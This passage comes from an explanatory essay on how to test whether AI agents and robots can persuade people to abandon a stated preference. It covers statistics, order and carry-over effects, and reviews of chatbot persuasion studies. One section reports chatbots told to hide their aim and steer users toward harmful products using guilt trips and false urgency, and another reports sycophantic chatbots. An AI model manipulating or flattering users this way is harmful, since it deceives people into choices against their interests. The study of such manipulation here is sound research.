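| *The robot made me do it* | 179 | 59 or 60 | To about 43% |
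| Gummerum and colleagues | 172 | 51 to 61 | To about 44% |

The last column shows what these group sizes would allow in a preference-reversal test. It doesn't show how well each study answered its own question, since only the Lisbon experiment by Hashemian and colleagues asked people to give up a better option for a worse one. Counting pumps over 30 balloons, for example, gives more information about each person than a single yes-or-no choice.

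Small groups can be enough to detect a very large effect. In *Vid2Real HRI*, 11 of 13 people opened the door when the robot used speech and body language, compared with 1 of 13 in the baseline condition. A gap this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001), although the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 90 percentage points. Opening a door takes almost no effort, and nobody had to give up something they preferred, so a robot that tries to talk people out of their favourite prize will probably have a smaller effect.

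Small samples are a particular problem when researchers find no difference. In the Lisbon experiment, people rated the rewarding and punishing robots alike for warmth and discomfort. With 30 people per group, a comparison of average ratings has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is 0.72 standard deviations or more, which is large for a questionnaire. People may well have found the punishing robot somewhat colder without the experiment detecting it.

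## Does the order of ranking, talking and choosing change the answer?

A comparison group accounts for the people who would have switched anyway, but it can't show how ranking affected people's choices, because both groups ranked the prizes. If ranking the coffee first makes Nadia harder to persuade, the experiment will underestimate how much an agent would affect a shopper who had never ranked anything. This would be an *order effect*, a change in answers caused by the sequence in which options, questions or offers appear.

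### Does ranking first make people harder to persuade?

People may feel committed to what they have already said. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) asked some people to write down an estimate before they received more information. This made their final answers substantially less accurate because they neglected the new information, which Falk and Zimmermann attribute to an internal desire to be consistent. An audience may add to the pressure, as Falk and Zimmermann (2011) found that people value consistency in others and expect others to value it in them. Nadia may therefore be more likely to stick with the coffee if she tells the robot her ranking than if she types it in private.

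Ranking may also draw attention to the alternatives. To put the notebook third, Nadia has to compare it with the mug and the socks, and she may notice things about it she would otherwise have missed. *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making* describes a theory that people process information more precisely when they compare options than when they judge each one alone. Comparing the items could help the agent, because Nadia has already thought about the notebook, or it could make her more certain that she wants the coffee.

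Experimenters can measure the effect of ranking by randomly assigning participants to four groups. Half of the participants rank the prizes and half do an unrelated task, and the agent then talks to half of the rankers and half of the non-rankers. The experimenters don't know which prize the non-rankers would have put third, so the agent promotes the notebook to everyone it talks to. The table shows invented figures for the share of each group that takes the notebook.

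| | No agent | Agent | Effect of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| Ranking first | 13% | 24% | 11 points |

Ranking makes people slightly less likely to take the notebook even without an agent. It also reduces the agent's effect by 4 points, which an experiment with only the bottom row could not reveal. Detecting a difference this small takes about 3,100 people per group, based on extending the earlier sample-size formula to four groups.

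Survey researchers have run experiments on about this scale. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared the two approaches in six experiments and found no significant difference. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) then repeated the test with 13,163 Americans from three sources. Three of its six experiments resemble a persuasion test, in that people read information or an argument and then gave their opinion. A randomly chosen share had also given their opinion beforehand.

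In all nine comparisons (three experiments with three samples each), the information had less effect on people who had already given an opinion. The reductions ranged from 10% to 56% and averaged about 26%, although only three of the nine were statistically significant on their own. In one sample, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the US federal budget raised support for it by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people who had not answered the question before, but by only 0.07 among those who had.

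This fits the commitment explanation better than the idea that asking first makes people easier to persuade. If ranking had the same average effect as answering the survey did, an agent with a measured persuasion effect of 22 percentage points would have had an effect of about 30 points on people who had not ranked anything. That estimate is rough at best, because the survey answers were opinions with nothing at stake.

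Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most cases, because it makes estimates much more precise. Clifford and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes around 1,000 people if they answer only once, and 200 to 600 if they also answer beforehand. In a preference-reversal test, researchers also need the initial ranking to know which favourite a person gave up.

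### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Experimenters may want Nadia to rank the prizes again after her final choice, to see whether the agent changed what she likes. Psychologists have used a similar sequence since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the *free-choice paradigm*. Participants rated a set of items, chose between two they had rated about the same, and then rated them all again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one, a pattern called the *spreading of alternatives*.

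The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. A person who turns down a poster she liked can reduce this discomfort by deciding she never liked it much. But *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change.

Suppose that 100 people each give two posters a score of 7 out of 10. Each person really likes one poster more and would score it 8 on average, and the other 6, but any single score comes out one point too high or too low. The tie at 7 arose because the better poster happened to get a low score and the worse one a high score. When these people choose a poster, 75 take the one they really prefer and 25 take the other. When they score both posters again, the errors average out, so the better poster gets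 8 on average and the worse one gets 6. The new averages are:

- chosen poster: (75 × 8 + 25 × 6) / 100 = 7.5
- rejected poster: (75 × 6 + 25 × 8) / 100 = 6.5

The posters' average scores both started at 7 and are now one point apart, although nobody's liking for either poster has changed. This is regression to the mean again, because most people chose the poster whose first score had been too low. If everyone had tossed a coin to choose, both averages would have stayed at 7.

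Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated 10,000 experiments in which preferences never changed. Choices between similar items produced a clear spread, while easy choices produced almost none. Dissonance theory predicts the same difference, so finding it in a real experiment is not evidence for the theory.

The same mistake can occur when one choice follows another. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two items they had rated equally, A and B, and then between the rejected item and a third, C. If a child picked A over B, there are three likely orders of preference: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. Only the first puts B above C, so we should expect children to pick B about a third of the time, not half. They picked it 37% of the time, and the original researchers took this as a sign that rejecting B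 had made children like it less.

### Ranking twice before choosing

In the poster example, the second scores would be the same if people gave them before choosing. Chen and Risen use this idea in their control group, who rank the items twice before choosing. Their choice cannot have caused a change between the two rankings, but it still shows which item they probably preferred all along.

In Chen and Risen's first study, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the ones they had first ranked seventh and ninth. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places among students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 places among those who chose after it. The difference between the groups was not significant.

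Researchers traditionally dropped people who chose their lower-ranked item, but they could do this only in the group that chose between the rankings. When Chen and Risen analysed their data this way, choosing seemed to have a significant effect (p = 0.046).

The students in that study had little chance of receiving the print they chose. In a second study, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose, and the figures were 1.94 places and 0.94 (p = 0.06). In each group across the two studies, between 22% and 30% of students chose the print they had ranked lower, although nobody had promoted it.

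Later research suggests that choosing does change preferences, but less than psychologists had thought. Izuma and Murayama combined four results from studies that dealt with the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40. This is the better estimate because it draws on more studies.

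In an experiment with real money, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no effect of earlier choices on later ones. People were first offered a gamble alongside another that was obviously better or obviously worse, so whether they took the first gamble revealed nothing about their taste. They then chose between that gamble and a new one. Across eight such pairs, people who had earlier taken the gambles chose them 6.05 times on average, and people who had earlier rejected them chose them 6.02 times. The analysis included 586 people, so it would probably have detected a sizeable effect.

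But dissonance theory applies to choices in which people give up something they like, and people give up little when they reject an obviously worse gamble. Nadia's choice between the coffee and the notebook is more like a choice between art prints, so a small effect is still plausible.

In the standard preference-reversal test, participants choose a prize last, so the choice cannot affect the earlier measurements. Order matters if participants rank the prizes again after choosing. People who took the notebook will tend to rank it higher than before, partly because they already liked it more than their first ranking suggested. Experimenters can check for this by asking a random half of the participants to re-rank the prizes after the conversation but before the final choice.

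An early choice could also make people harder to persuade. In the experiment with the toy robot Cozmo, students picked an item of clothing before Cozmo recommended the other one. If picking it made them like it a little more, they would have been less likely to switch.

### Can a trivial choice affect later preferences?

In *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, Hornsby and Love (2020) argue that a choice also changes how people feel about similar things. In their model, a person has an ideal value for each feature of a product, such as the bitterness of a beer. After each choice, these ideals move towards the features of the chosen product, especially those the rejected one lacked. They simulated a person with no strong initial preference making 10,000 choices between two types of product. A few chance choices at the start led to a strong preference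 for one type.

They then tested the idea on people. In one experiment, about 1,000 participants designed a cartoon robot by choosing its colours and textures, and met a second robot made from the options they had turned down. Both robots turned round to show randomly assigned patterns on their backs. Participants tended to prefer the pattern that only their own robot had, and their least favourite was the one that only the other robot had. Because the patterns were random, participants' design choices couldn't have revealed an existing taste for them, so this experiment avoids Chen and Risen's objection. However, the second robot frowned and disliked the participant's design, so people may have been taking sides.

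In the other experiment, 953 Americans voted for one of two invented politicians on trivial grounds, such as whether he liked cats or dogs. The politicians then revealed opposing views on abortion, immigration or trade. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants' median agreement with the right-wing view was 56 when their chosen candidate held it and 39 when their candidate held the left-wing view. The difference was large among people who favoured the Republicans (82 versus 49.5) but not quite statistically significant among those who favoured the Democrats (40 versus 31.5).

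The researchers had not asked people for their views on the issue beforehand, and the words "your candidate" appeared beside the slider, which may have encouraged people to agree with him. Even so, the result is a good reason not to let Nadia choose the robot's name or voice just before it tries to persuade her, because choosing might make her more receptive to the robot.

### Position and speaking order

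A prize's position on the screen can affect how often people choose it. In Alós-Ferrer and Granic's experiment, people chose a gamble 3.6 percentage points more often when it was on the right of the screen. If the notebook always appeared in the best position among the four prizes, some people would choose it for that reason alone, just as shoppers might pick a sponsored item because it is at the top of the list.

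Speaking order could matter when two agents compete, like the Expert and the Joker in the coffee-capsule experiment. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) suggest that people quickly form a tentative view of a new option and then interpret later information to fit it. The robot that speaks first might therefore have an advantage, although the last one to speak is fresher in people's minds. Hashemian and colleagues swapped the robots' voices, but this doesn't balance the speaking order, so experimenters have to swap that separately.

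Researchers also have to decide whether to offer the target before or after the favourite. *Counterbalancing* means using each order equally often. Suppose people are 6 percentage points more likely to take the target when it comes second, whether or not they have talked to an agent.

| | Target offered first | Target offered second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 27% | 33% | 30% |
| No agent | 5% | 11% | 8% |
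| Persuasion effect | 22 points | 22 points | 22 points |

If an experimenter offered the target second to everyone who met the agent and first to everyone else, they would report an effect of 33 − 5 = 28 points. Counterbalancing the order within each group removes the extra 6 points, leaving 22. Using the same order for everyone would also give 22 points here, but the experimenter wouldn't know whether the result held for the other order.

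Four prizes can appear in 24 orders. Software can pick one at random for each participant, or use a set of four orders in which each prize appears once in every position.

Counterbalancing can't help if the order changes how well the agent persuades people. Suppose the switch rates with the agent were 20% when the target came first and 40% when it came second. The average would still be 30% and the overall persuasion effect 22 points, but the effect would be 15 points when the target came first and 29 when it came second. Experimenters should therefore also report the results for each order.

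### When the first round affects the second

To recruit fewer participants, an experimenter might put everyone through two rounds, one with the agent and one without, and have half of them meet the agent first. The risk is *carry-over*, in which the first round affects the second.

Suppose the agent raises the switch rate from 8% to 30%, but people who met it in the first round remember its arguments in the second, when the agent is absent. As a result, 16% of them switch in that second round instead of the usual 8%.

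| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Agent first | 30% (agent) | 16% (no agent) |
| Agent second | 8% (no agent) | 30% (agent) |

The persuasion effect is 22 points in the first round and 30 − 16 = 14 in the second, for an average of 18. That average is 4 points too low, even though the experimenter used both orders equally often. Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the error is half the gap between the two groups' carry-over. Here, carry-over is 8 points for those who met the agent first and zero for the others. If everyone became 5 points more likely to switch in the second round because they were bored with their favourite, the carry-over would be equal in both groups and would cancel out.

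Researchers often test for unequal carry-over and combine the rounds if they don't find any. Liu and Zhang show that this test is usually weaker than the test for the main effect, so it can easily miss unequal carry-over. To illustrate, they took data from 453 people who had rated their support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". They subtracted 0.20 points from one group's second answers on a three-point scale to create an artificial carry-over, and the test did not detect it.

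Liu and Zhang recommend explaining why carry-over should be equal and reporting how large a gap would overturn the conclusion. They found that many published survey results would hold under plausible gaps. I think equal carry-over would be hard to defend in a persuasion experiment, because Nadia can't unhear what the agent told her about the notebook, so separate groups are safer. If an experimenter has already run two rounds, the first is still a valid experiment by itself.

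### Does being persuaded once make people easier to persuade again?

Carry-over can also occur when an agent makes several attempts, as in the Lisbon experiment, where a robot tried three times to persuade each person. In *The influence of influence*, Chesney, Chuah and colleagues (2016) studied repeated persuasion between people, with real money at stake. In each of nine rounds, a "receiver" had to answer a question about two pictures she could not see, such as which contained more black. She first had 90 seconds to exchange text messages with a "sender" who had seen the pictures. She then answered and staked up to 100 tokens on her answer. A right answer earned her half her stake and a wrong one lost all of it, so betting paid off on average only if she was more than two-thirds sure.

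Senders could earn more if receivers staked more, so they had a reason to sound convincing. Each of the 108 receivers met a different, anonymous sender in every round. The researchers measured influence as the difference between a receiver's stake after the chat and her stake in an earlier task without a chat.

Receivers who were influenced more by one sender tended to be influenced more by the next. For example, an extra 10 tokens of influence in the second round went with about 3 more tokens in the third. This link was statistically significant in five of the eight rounds where the researchers could test it. There was also some evidence of a link two rounds later, in three of seven cases. Senders who had just succeeded were generally no more likely to succeed with the next receiver.

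Chesney and colleagues suggest that excitement from one round might last into the next, or that receivers wanted to act consistently, but their data can't separate these explanations. Part of the link could also come from how they measured influence. They compared stakes in several rounds with the same earlier stake, so a receiver who happened to bet very little the first time would seem easy to influence in all of them.

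Whatever the cause, several rounds with one person give less information than the same number of rounds with different people. If *n* people each face *m* attempts, and the correlation between any two of a person's answers is *ρ*, the data are worth about

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. With 30 people, three attempts each and a correlation of 0.3, this is 90/1.6, or about 56. An experimenter who counted 90 separate observations would report a margin of error that was too narrow, since the true one is about 26% wider. Statistical methods that group the answers by person can correct this.

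Those methods don't solve another problem, which arises if the agent tries again only with people who refused the first time. Suppose that half of 100 participants always have a 60% chance of switching and the other half always have a 10% chance. On the first attempt, 35 people switch. Of the 65 who refuse, 20 are from the first half and 45 from the second, so only 16 or 17 of them, about 25%, will switch on the next attempt. The rate falls because many of the people who were easiest to persuade have already left the group, even though the agent is as persuasive as before.

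To test whether repeated persuasion attempts change the agent's influence, experimenters can randomly assign people to hear its pitch in all three rounds or only in the last. People in the last-round-only group talk to the agent about something unrelated in the first two rounds. If everyone takes part in the final round and ranks a new set of prizes, the difference between the groups' switch rates in that round measures how the earlier attempts changed the agent's influence.

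## Can a chatbot move people off a position they have already stated?

A chatbot can change a position someone has already stated, at least when it is instructed to push for something else. Most of the evidence comes from people who gave an opinion or divided imaginary resources, so they lost nothing by changing their answer. In two experiments with real money, the chatbot only gave advice. There was no detectable effect on average donations in one, and in the other people moved a little away from the answer they first leaned towards.

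### Advice from a chatbot with nothing to promote

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot received a description of the £97 lottery and an instruction to stay on topic. It was not told to favor any amount, so the experiment had no target option. About 420 of the 572 participants decided how to split the prize, and the rest served as human advisers.

Average donations (£25.80 with the chatbot, £28.30 with a person and £30.40 with no conversation) did not differ significantly. The researchers measured the support for "no difference" using Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. The data were 5.9 times as likely if human advice had no effect as if it had one, and 5.2 times as likely if human and chatbot advice had the same effect as if their effects differed. They were only 2.4 times as likely if chatbot advice had no effect as if it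 had one, which is weak evidence that it had none.

The published test implies a 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's effect on the average donation that runs from a £10 reduction to a £1 increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the experiment needed the chatbot to change the average donation by at least about £8, more than a quarter of what people gave without advice.

Before talking to an adviser, people said how much they would give, and they mostly stuck to it. Their first answers accounted for about 69% of the variation in their final donations, and only five of these 294 people changed their donation by more than £50. The group without advice gave no first answer, so we can't tell how much people's answers would have changed without a conversation. If stating an amount itself affects what people give, the comparison with that group also mixes the effect of the advice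 with the effect of being asked twice.

People found the chatbot's advice convincing, but it may have changed their choices so little because the chatbot adapted to each person. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversation, it named an amount only 64% of the time, and those amounts averaged £36.70. A chatbot that argued for giving all £97 would have been a harder test of whether people keep to their first answer.

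The average can also stay the same when people move in opposite directions. Suppose one person plans to give £10 and another £70, and a chatbot suggests about £40 to both. If they then give £15 and £65, the chatbot has influenced both of them, but the average is still £40.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether a chatbot can move people off a stated position. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, most with real payoffs. In one task, people decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Before deciding, everyone said which way they were leaning, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". They then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to the decision. Both groups had stated a leaning, so comparing them removes both choice noise and any effect of having committed to an answer.

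Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made clearly different choices. Talking to the chatbot narrowed the gap between their choices by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in only one. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the gap would widen, because chatbots tend to be *sycophantic*, meaning they flatter users and agree with them. This chatbot was sycophantic too, since 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning, but the other 38% may have included things the user had not considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning, it pulled them away from it less, and the gap was not significantly different from the gap without a conversation.

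These figures don't measure how many people reversed their decision. Someone who leaned towards sending a substantial amount and then sent $1.80 instead of $2.00 contributes to the effect without reversing her decision. A leaning is also a weaker commitment than a ranking, because participants only pressed one of two buttons.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave their chatbots a target option and told them to hide it. Each of the 233 participants worked through three scenarios, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that might not exist and one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget.

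Participants rated the four options from 1 to 10, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the person's choice. All the chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but with different instructions. The neutral one was told to help the user. The manipulative one was told to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. It earned 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

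| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Based on the percentages in the table, the odds of a harmful change were about 4.0 times as high with the manipulative chatbot as with the neutral one for purchases, and 5.0 times as high for emotional problems. For the chatbot with tactics, the odds ratios were about 3.7 and 4.8. The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful changes in the purchase scenarios, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the manipulative one. Those figures would lower the purchase odds ratios to about 3.0 for the manipulative chatbot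 and 2.6 for the chatbot with tactics.

Giving the chatbot a list of tactics made no detectable difference to people's choices, so a hidden aim was enough to shift them. Most participants described the manipulative chatbots as helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of those who used the manipulative chatbot without the tactics, and 29% of those who used the one with them, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

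The percentages differ from the switch rates discussed so far because a "harmful change" includes moving from one harmful option to another, whether or not the chatbot was promoting the new one. The ratings of the target option are more direct evidence. After the conversation, people who had talked to a manipulative chatbot rated the target option 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than people who had talked to the neutral chatbot.

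The comparison with the neutral chatbot probably makes the manipulation look stronger than it was. The neutral chatbot was meant to help, and it moved many people towards the good option. The difference between the groups therefore includes the effects of both chatbots, as it would in a comparison with an agent that promotes the opposite option. A group that rated the options twice without a conversation would have separated the two effects.

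Participants also had little reason to defend their first ratings. They were judging what would suit an imaginary user with a fixed budget, the products had no brand names, and nobody received what they chose. They earned about £8 whatever they decided, and the best 10% earned a bonus for the quality of their conversation and for finishing on time. People whom a chatbot persuaded to choose a bad fitness tracker might be more careful when spending their own money.

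### Asking for a small change

In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots*, a Pepper robot running on a language model openly tried to get people to give more to whichever option they had given least. Twelve people each completed three tasks, dividing 100 Swiss francs among three charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. The researchers had invented all three charities, so no real money reached them.

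Participants did what the robot suggested in 22 of 36 attempts, or 61%. They agreed most often about food (9 of 12) and least often about the charities (6 of 12). The option that had started with the least gained 32% on average. For someone who had given a charity 20 francs, a 32% increase would be about 6 francs.

The robot asked for very little. In the charity task it always suggested moving 10 francs, and in the others it asked for averages of 1.7 lessons and 34 grams. Participants' broader attitudes to the topics showed no sign of change afterwards. One participant told the interviewer the robot was not persuasive at all, although she had agreed to all three of its suggestions. In the donation experiment, by contrast, people found the chatbot convincing but gave about the same amount.

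Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge is power?*, ran a larger version online. The 113 participants chatted with "Charlie", an agent that used a small language model and appeared as video clips of a Pepper robot. They imagined dividing hours of exercise among three training programmes, choosing among nutrition plans, and investing in fictional companies. After each conversation, they could change their division. The researchers measured persuasion as a share of the largest possible increase:

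persuasion = (final amount − first amount) / (total − first amount)

If someone first gives cardio one of her six hours and later gives it two, she has made (2 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 20%, of the possible increase. Participants moved in the direction Charlie suggested in 45.8% of the 297 conversations, but the average shift was only 8.6% of what was possible. That would be about 26 minutes for someone who started with one hour of cardio.

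Both figures could occur without anyone giving up their first choice. Suppose 100 people each split €100, giving €55 to their favourite option, €25 to the second and €20 to the last. The agent asks them to move €15 from their favourite to the last option. If 46 agree, the agreement rate is 46% and the average shift is €6.90, or 8.6% of the €80 that could have moved to the last option. But those 46 people now give €40 to their favourite, €25 to the second and €35 to the last, so their favourite still gets the most.

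Neither study had a group that divided the resources twice without persuasion, so some of the changes were probably regression to the mean. A person who gives nothing to an option can only keep it at zero or raise it, so even random changes will look like agreement with the agent. Just before their final division, participants in the online study also rated how convincing Charlie's messages were. Some who rated them convincing may have moved a few hours to be consistent.

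The researchers designed the online study to compare versions of Charlie, not to show that it could persuade people at all, so they chose the three topics on which people had been easiest to persuade in a pilot. The average shift was 6.4% when Charlie had only basic instructions and 11.0% when it also had information about the participant, such as their age and previous conversations. The statistical model linked this information to persuasion mainly through people's opinion of Charlie, but some of its results changed when the researchers measured those opinions differently.

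Participants could win one of ten €50 gift cards, whatever they chose. The physical robot had a higher rate of agreement, but this does not show that it was more persuasive. The two studies used different tasks, language models and participants, and the robot's 36 attempts involved only 12 people.

### Winning an argument about policy

Choosing between policies is closer to giving up a first choice, because a participant can pick only one. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, which included the experiment with assigned values described earlier, also had a version in which people acted on their own values. Before the game, participants said whether they wanted things such as the safety of AI systems or the speed of their development to increase or decrease. They then saw partial information about three invented policy proposals and chose one. A persuader, either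 a person or OpenAI's o3 model, tried to get them to switch to another.

The persuader knew all nine facts about the proposals and the participant was missing four, so the persuader could reveal the facts that helped persuade her and leave out the others. In one condition, the persuader could also see what the participant knew and how she had answered the survey. In the other, the persuader had to ask her.

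| Persuader | Could see the participant's answers | Could not see them |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94% of 18 games | 43% of 23 games |
| Human | 54% of 48 games | 37% of 57 games |

The difference between o3 and the human persuaders was statistically significant only when they could see the answers. That result held when the researchers used looser rules for excluding games. The gap between o3's two results did not hold under those rules, and it is uncertain anyway because the results come from 18 and 23 games.

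The researchers dropped 224 of the 370 completed games because the participant's first choice did not match the values they had inferred from her survey answers. Participants made these choices before the conversation, so the exclusions should not favour either persuader. But the remaining participants' first choices fitted their stated values unusually well, so the results may not apply to everyone else.

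The study compared its success rates with a baseline of 7.5%, which is how often random disclosures would win over a computer program that always picks the best option for its assigned values. This baseline doesn't account for random variation in people's choices. People choosing among three unfamiliar policies might change their minds far more than 7.5% of the time, especially since the screen told them, "You should listen to the other player to help make your choice." Participants who knew they were missing information had a good reason to follow this advice.

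The researchers also calculated how often the same disclosures would have persuaded the program if it had held each participant's inferred values. The rate was 12% for o3 and 4% for the human persuaders, while their actual success rates across both conditions were 66% and 45%. The researchers think persuaders often changed how much people cared about each issue. Other possible explanations are that the survey measured those values badly and that some people just wanted to cooperate.

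*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has much larger samples and a better comparison group. In its first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with that group, the AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the policies and prepared for about eight hours, raised it by 8.3.

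Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The 48% includes some people close to the midpoint who would have crossed it anyway. Choice noise should affect the AI and human comparisons about equally, so the AI's advantage of 16.5 percentage points is better evidence of persuasion than the 48%.

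The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. Another group of AI persuaders, limited to human length and speed, did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In the donation experiment, the chatbot also wrote far more than the human advisers, but donations hardly differed. A likely reason is that extra information changes people's answers only if most of it supports the same answer.

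### Why do the results differ?

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to know what caused the different results.

| Study | What the agent promoted | What participants' answers decided | What happened in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | Nothing | How to split a real prize | No conversation and no first answer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Nothing | Real payoffs in most tasks | First leaning, but no conversation |
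| Sabour and colleagues | One harmful option | Nothing | First ratings and a helpful chatbot |
| *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* | The option with the least | Nothing | No unpersuaded group |
| Vonschallen and colleagues | The option with the least | Nothing | No unpersuaded group |
| *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, own values | An assigned proposal | No real policy | Simulated random disclosures |
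| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy attitudes | An assigned policy | Nothing | First rating and an unrelated chat |

The instruction to persuade is the best-supported explanation. Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots that used the same model with different instructions, and the results differed greatly. Telling the chatbot to persuade also made a large difference in the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, where people stated no first choice.

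The effect of stakes is harder to judge because the two studies in the table whose agents had nothing to promote are also the two that used real money. These studies alone don't show whether people kept their answers because nobody pushed them or because they had money at stake.

Hackenburg and colleagues' final experiment suggests that the lack of a push mattered more. An AI tasked with raising real money for Save the Children was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. So a chatbot can affect what people do with real money when it is given a clear aim. The aim may explain the difference from the lottery experiment, but this is still conjecture because the two experiments also differed in the charity, the AI models and the way people gave.

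Even if real stakes don't prevent persuasion, they may change which kinds work. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the AI's effects on people's attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on signing. People who learned more from the conversation tended to change their attitudes more but were not more likely to sign. A chatbot that moves survey answers by 13 points might therefore have a much larger or smaller effect on a choice like Nadia's.

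The strength of the first position probably matters too, though none of these studies deliberately varied it. A person deciding whether to keep £97 knows what she could do with the money, while a person rating unbranded fitness trackers for someone else has much less to go on. More than a quarter of such ratings moved to a harmful option even after a conversation with the neutral chatbot. Participants in that study were more likely to keep the good option in the emotional scenarios (30%) than in the purchases (13%). Sabour and colleagues suggest that people rely on their intuition about emotional problems and trust a chatbot more about products, but did not test this.

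Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy (8.7 points, against 3.7 among those who initially agreed). It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). The first difference may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale. Neither comparison measures how firmly people held their views, since someone can rate a policy at 20 out of 100 and barely care about it.

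An experimenter could adapt the lottery to separate the effect of the chatbot's instructions from the effect of real stakes. Everyone would first state a donation. The chatbot would then either give neutral advice or argue for giving £20 more, and the prize would be either real or imaginary, with each combination assigned at random. Two more groups, one for each kind of prize, would talk to the chatbot about something unrelated. If first answers predicted final ones as well as they did for Maier and colleagues, detecting a £5 difference between two groups would take about 115 people in each, instead of about 365 without first answers. Asking people how sure they are of their first answer would show whether the chatbot mainly moves those who were unsure.

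## How far can a chatbot steer a choice that has not yet been made?

Most shoppers don't rank the products before they ask for advice. Steering designs therefore leave out the ranking and assign the promoted option at random. In these experiments, chatbots have steered large shares of participants, even towards an investment that was certain to pay less.

### What random assignment gains and loses

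Suppose the experimenters skip Nadia's ranking and recruit 200 people. The agent promotes the notebook to a randomly chosen half of them and the mug to the other half. Forty people in the first group take the notebook, compared with 15 in the second. Apart from chance, the groups differ only in what the agent promoted, so the estimated effect of promoting the notebook instead of the mug is 25 percentage points.

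When participants don't rank the options first, they can't profit from a false ranking and haven't committed themselves to a favourite. Regression to the mean isn't a threat either, because the experimenters don't pick a target that came low in someone's first answer. The method also works with thousands of products, which would be too many for anyone to rank.

The drawback is that researchers cannot show that anyone gave up a favourite. A participant who takes the notebook may have wanted it from the start, or may have had no preference until the agent spoke.

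*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. A shopping assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 chatted with 528 people in the UK about two novels by Haruki Murakami, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers chose books with similar prices and ratings so that few people would have a strong favourite. They told the assistant to promote one novel to some participants and the other to the rest. Participants then said which book they would want to buy, but nobody bought or received one.

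Werner and colleagues report that 36% of consumers would switch if the assistant promoted the other book. Each person chose only once, so this figure comes from comparing two groups. If, for example, 68% chose *Norwegian Wood* when the assistant promoted it and 32% chose it when the assistant promoted *Kafka on the Shore*, the difference is 36 points. This means that the choices of at least 36% of people depended on the assistant's instructions. The true share would be higher if some people reacted against the sales pitch.

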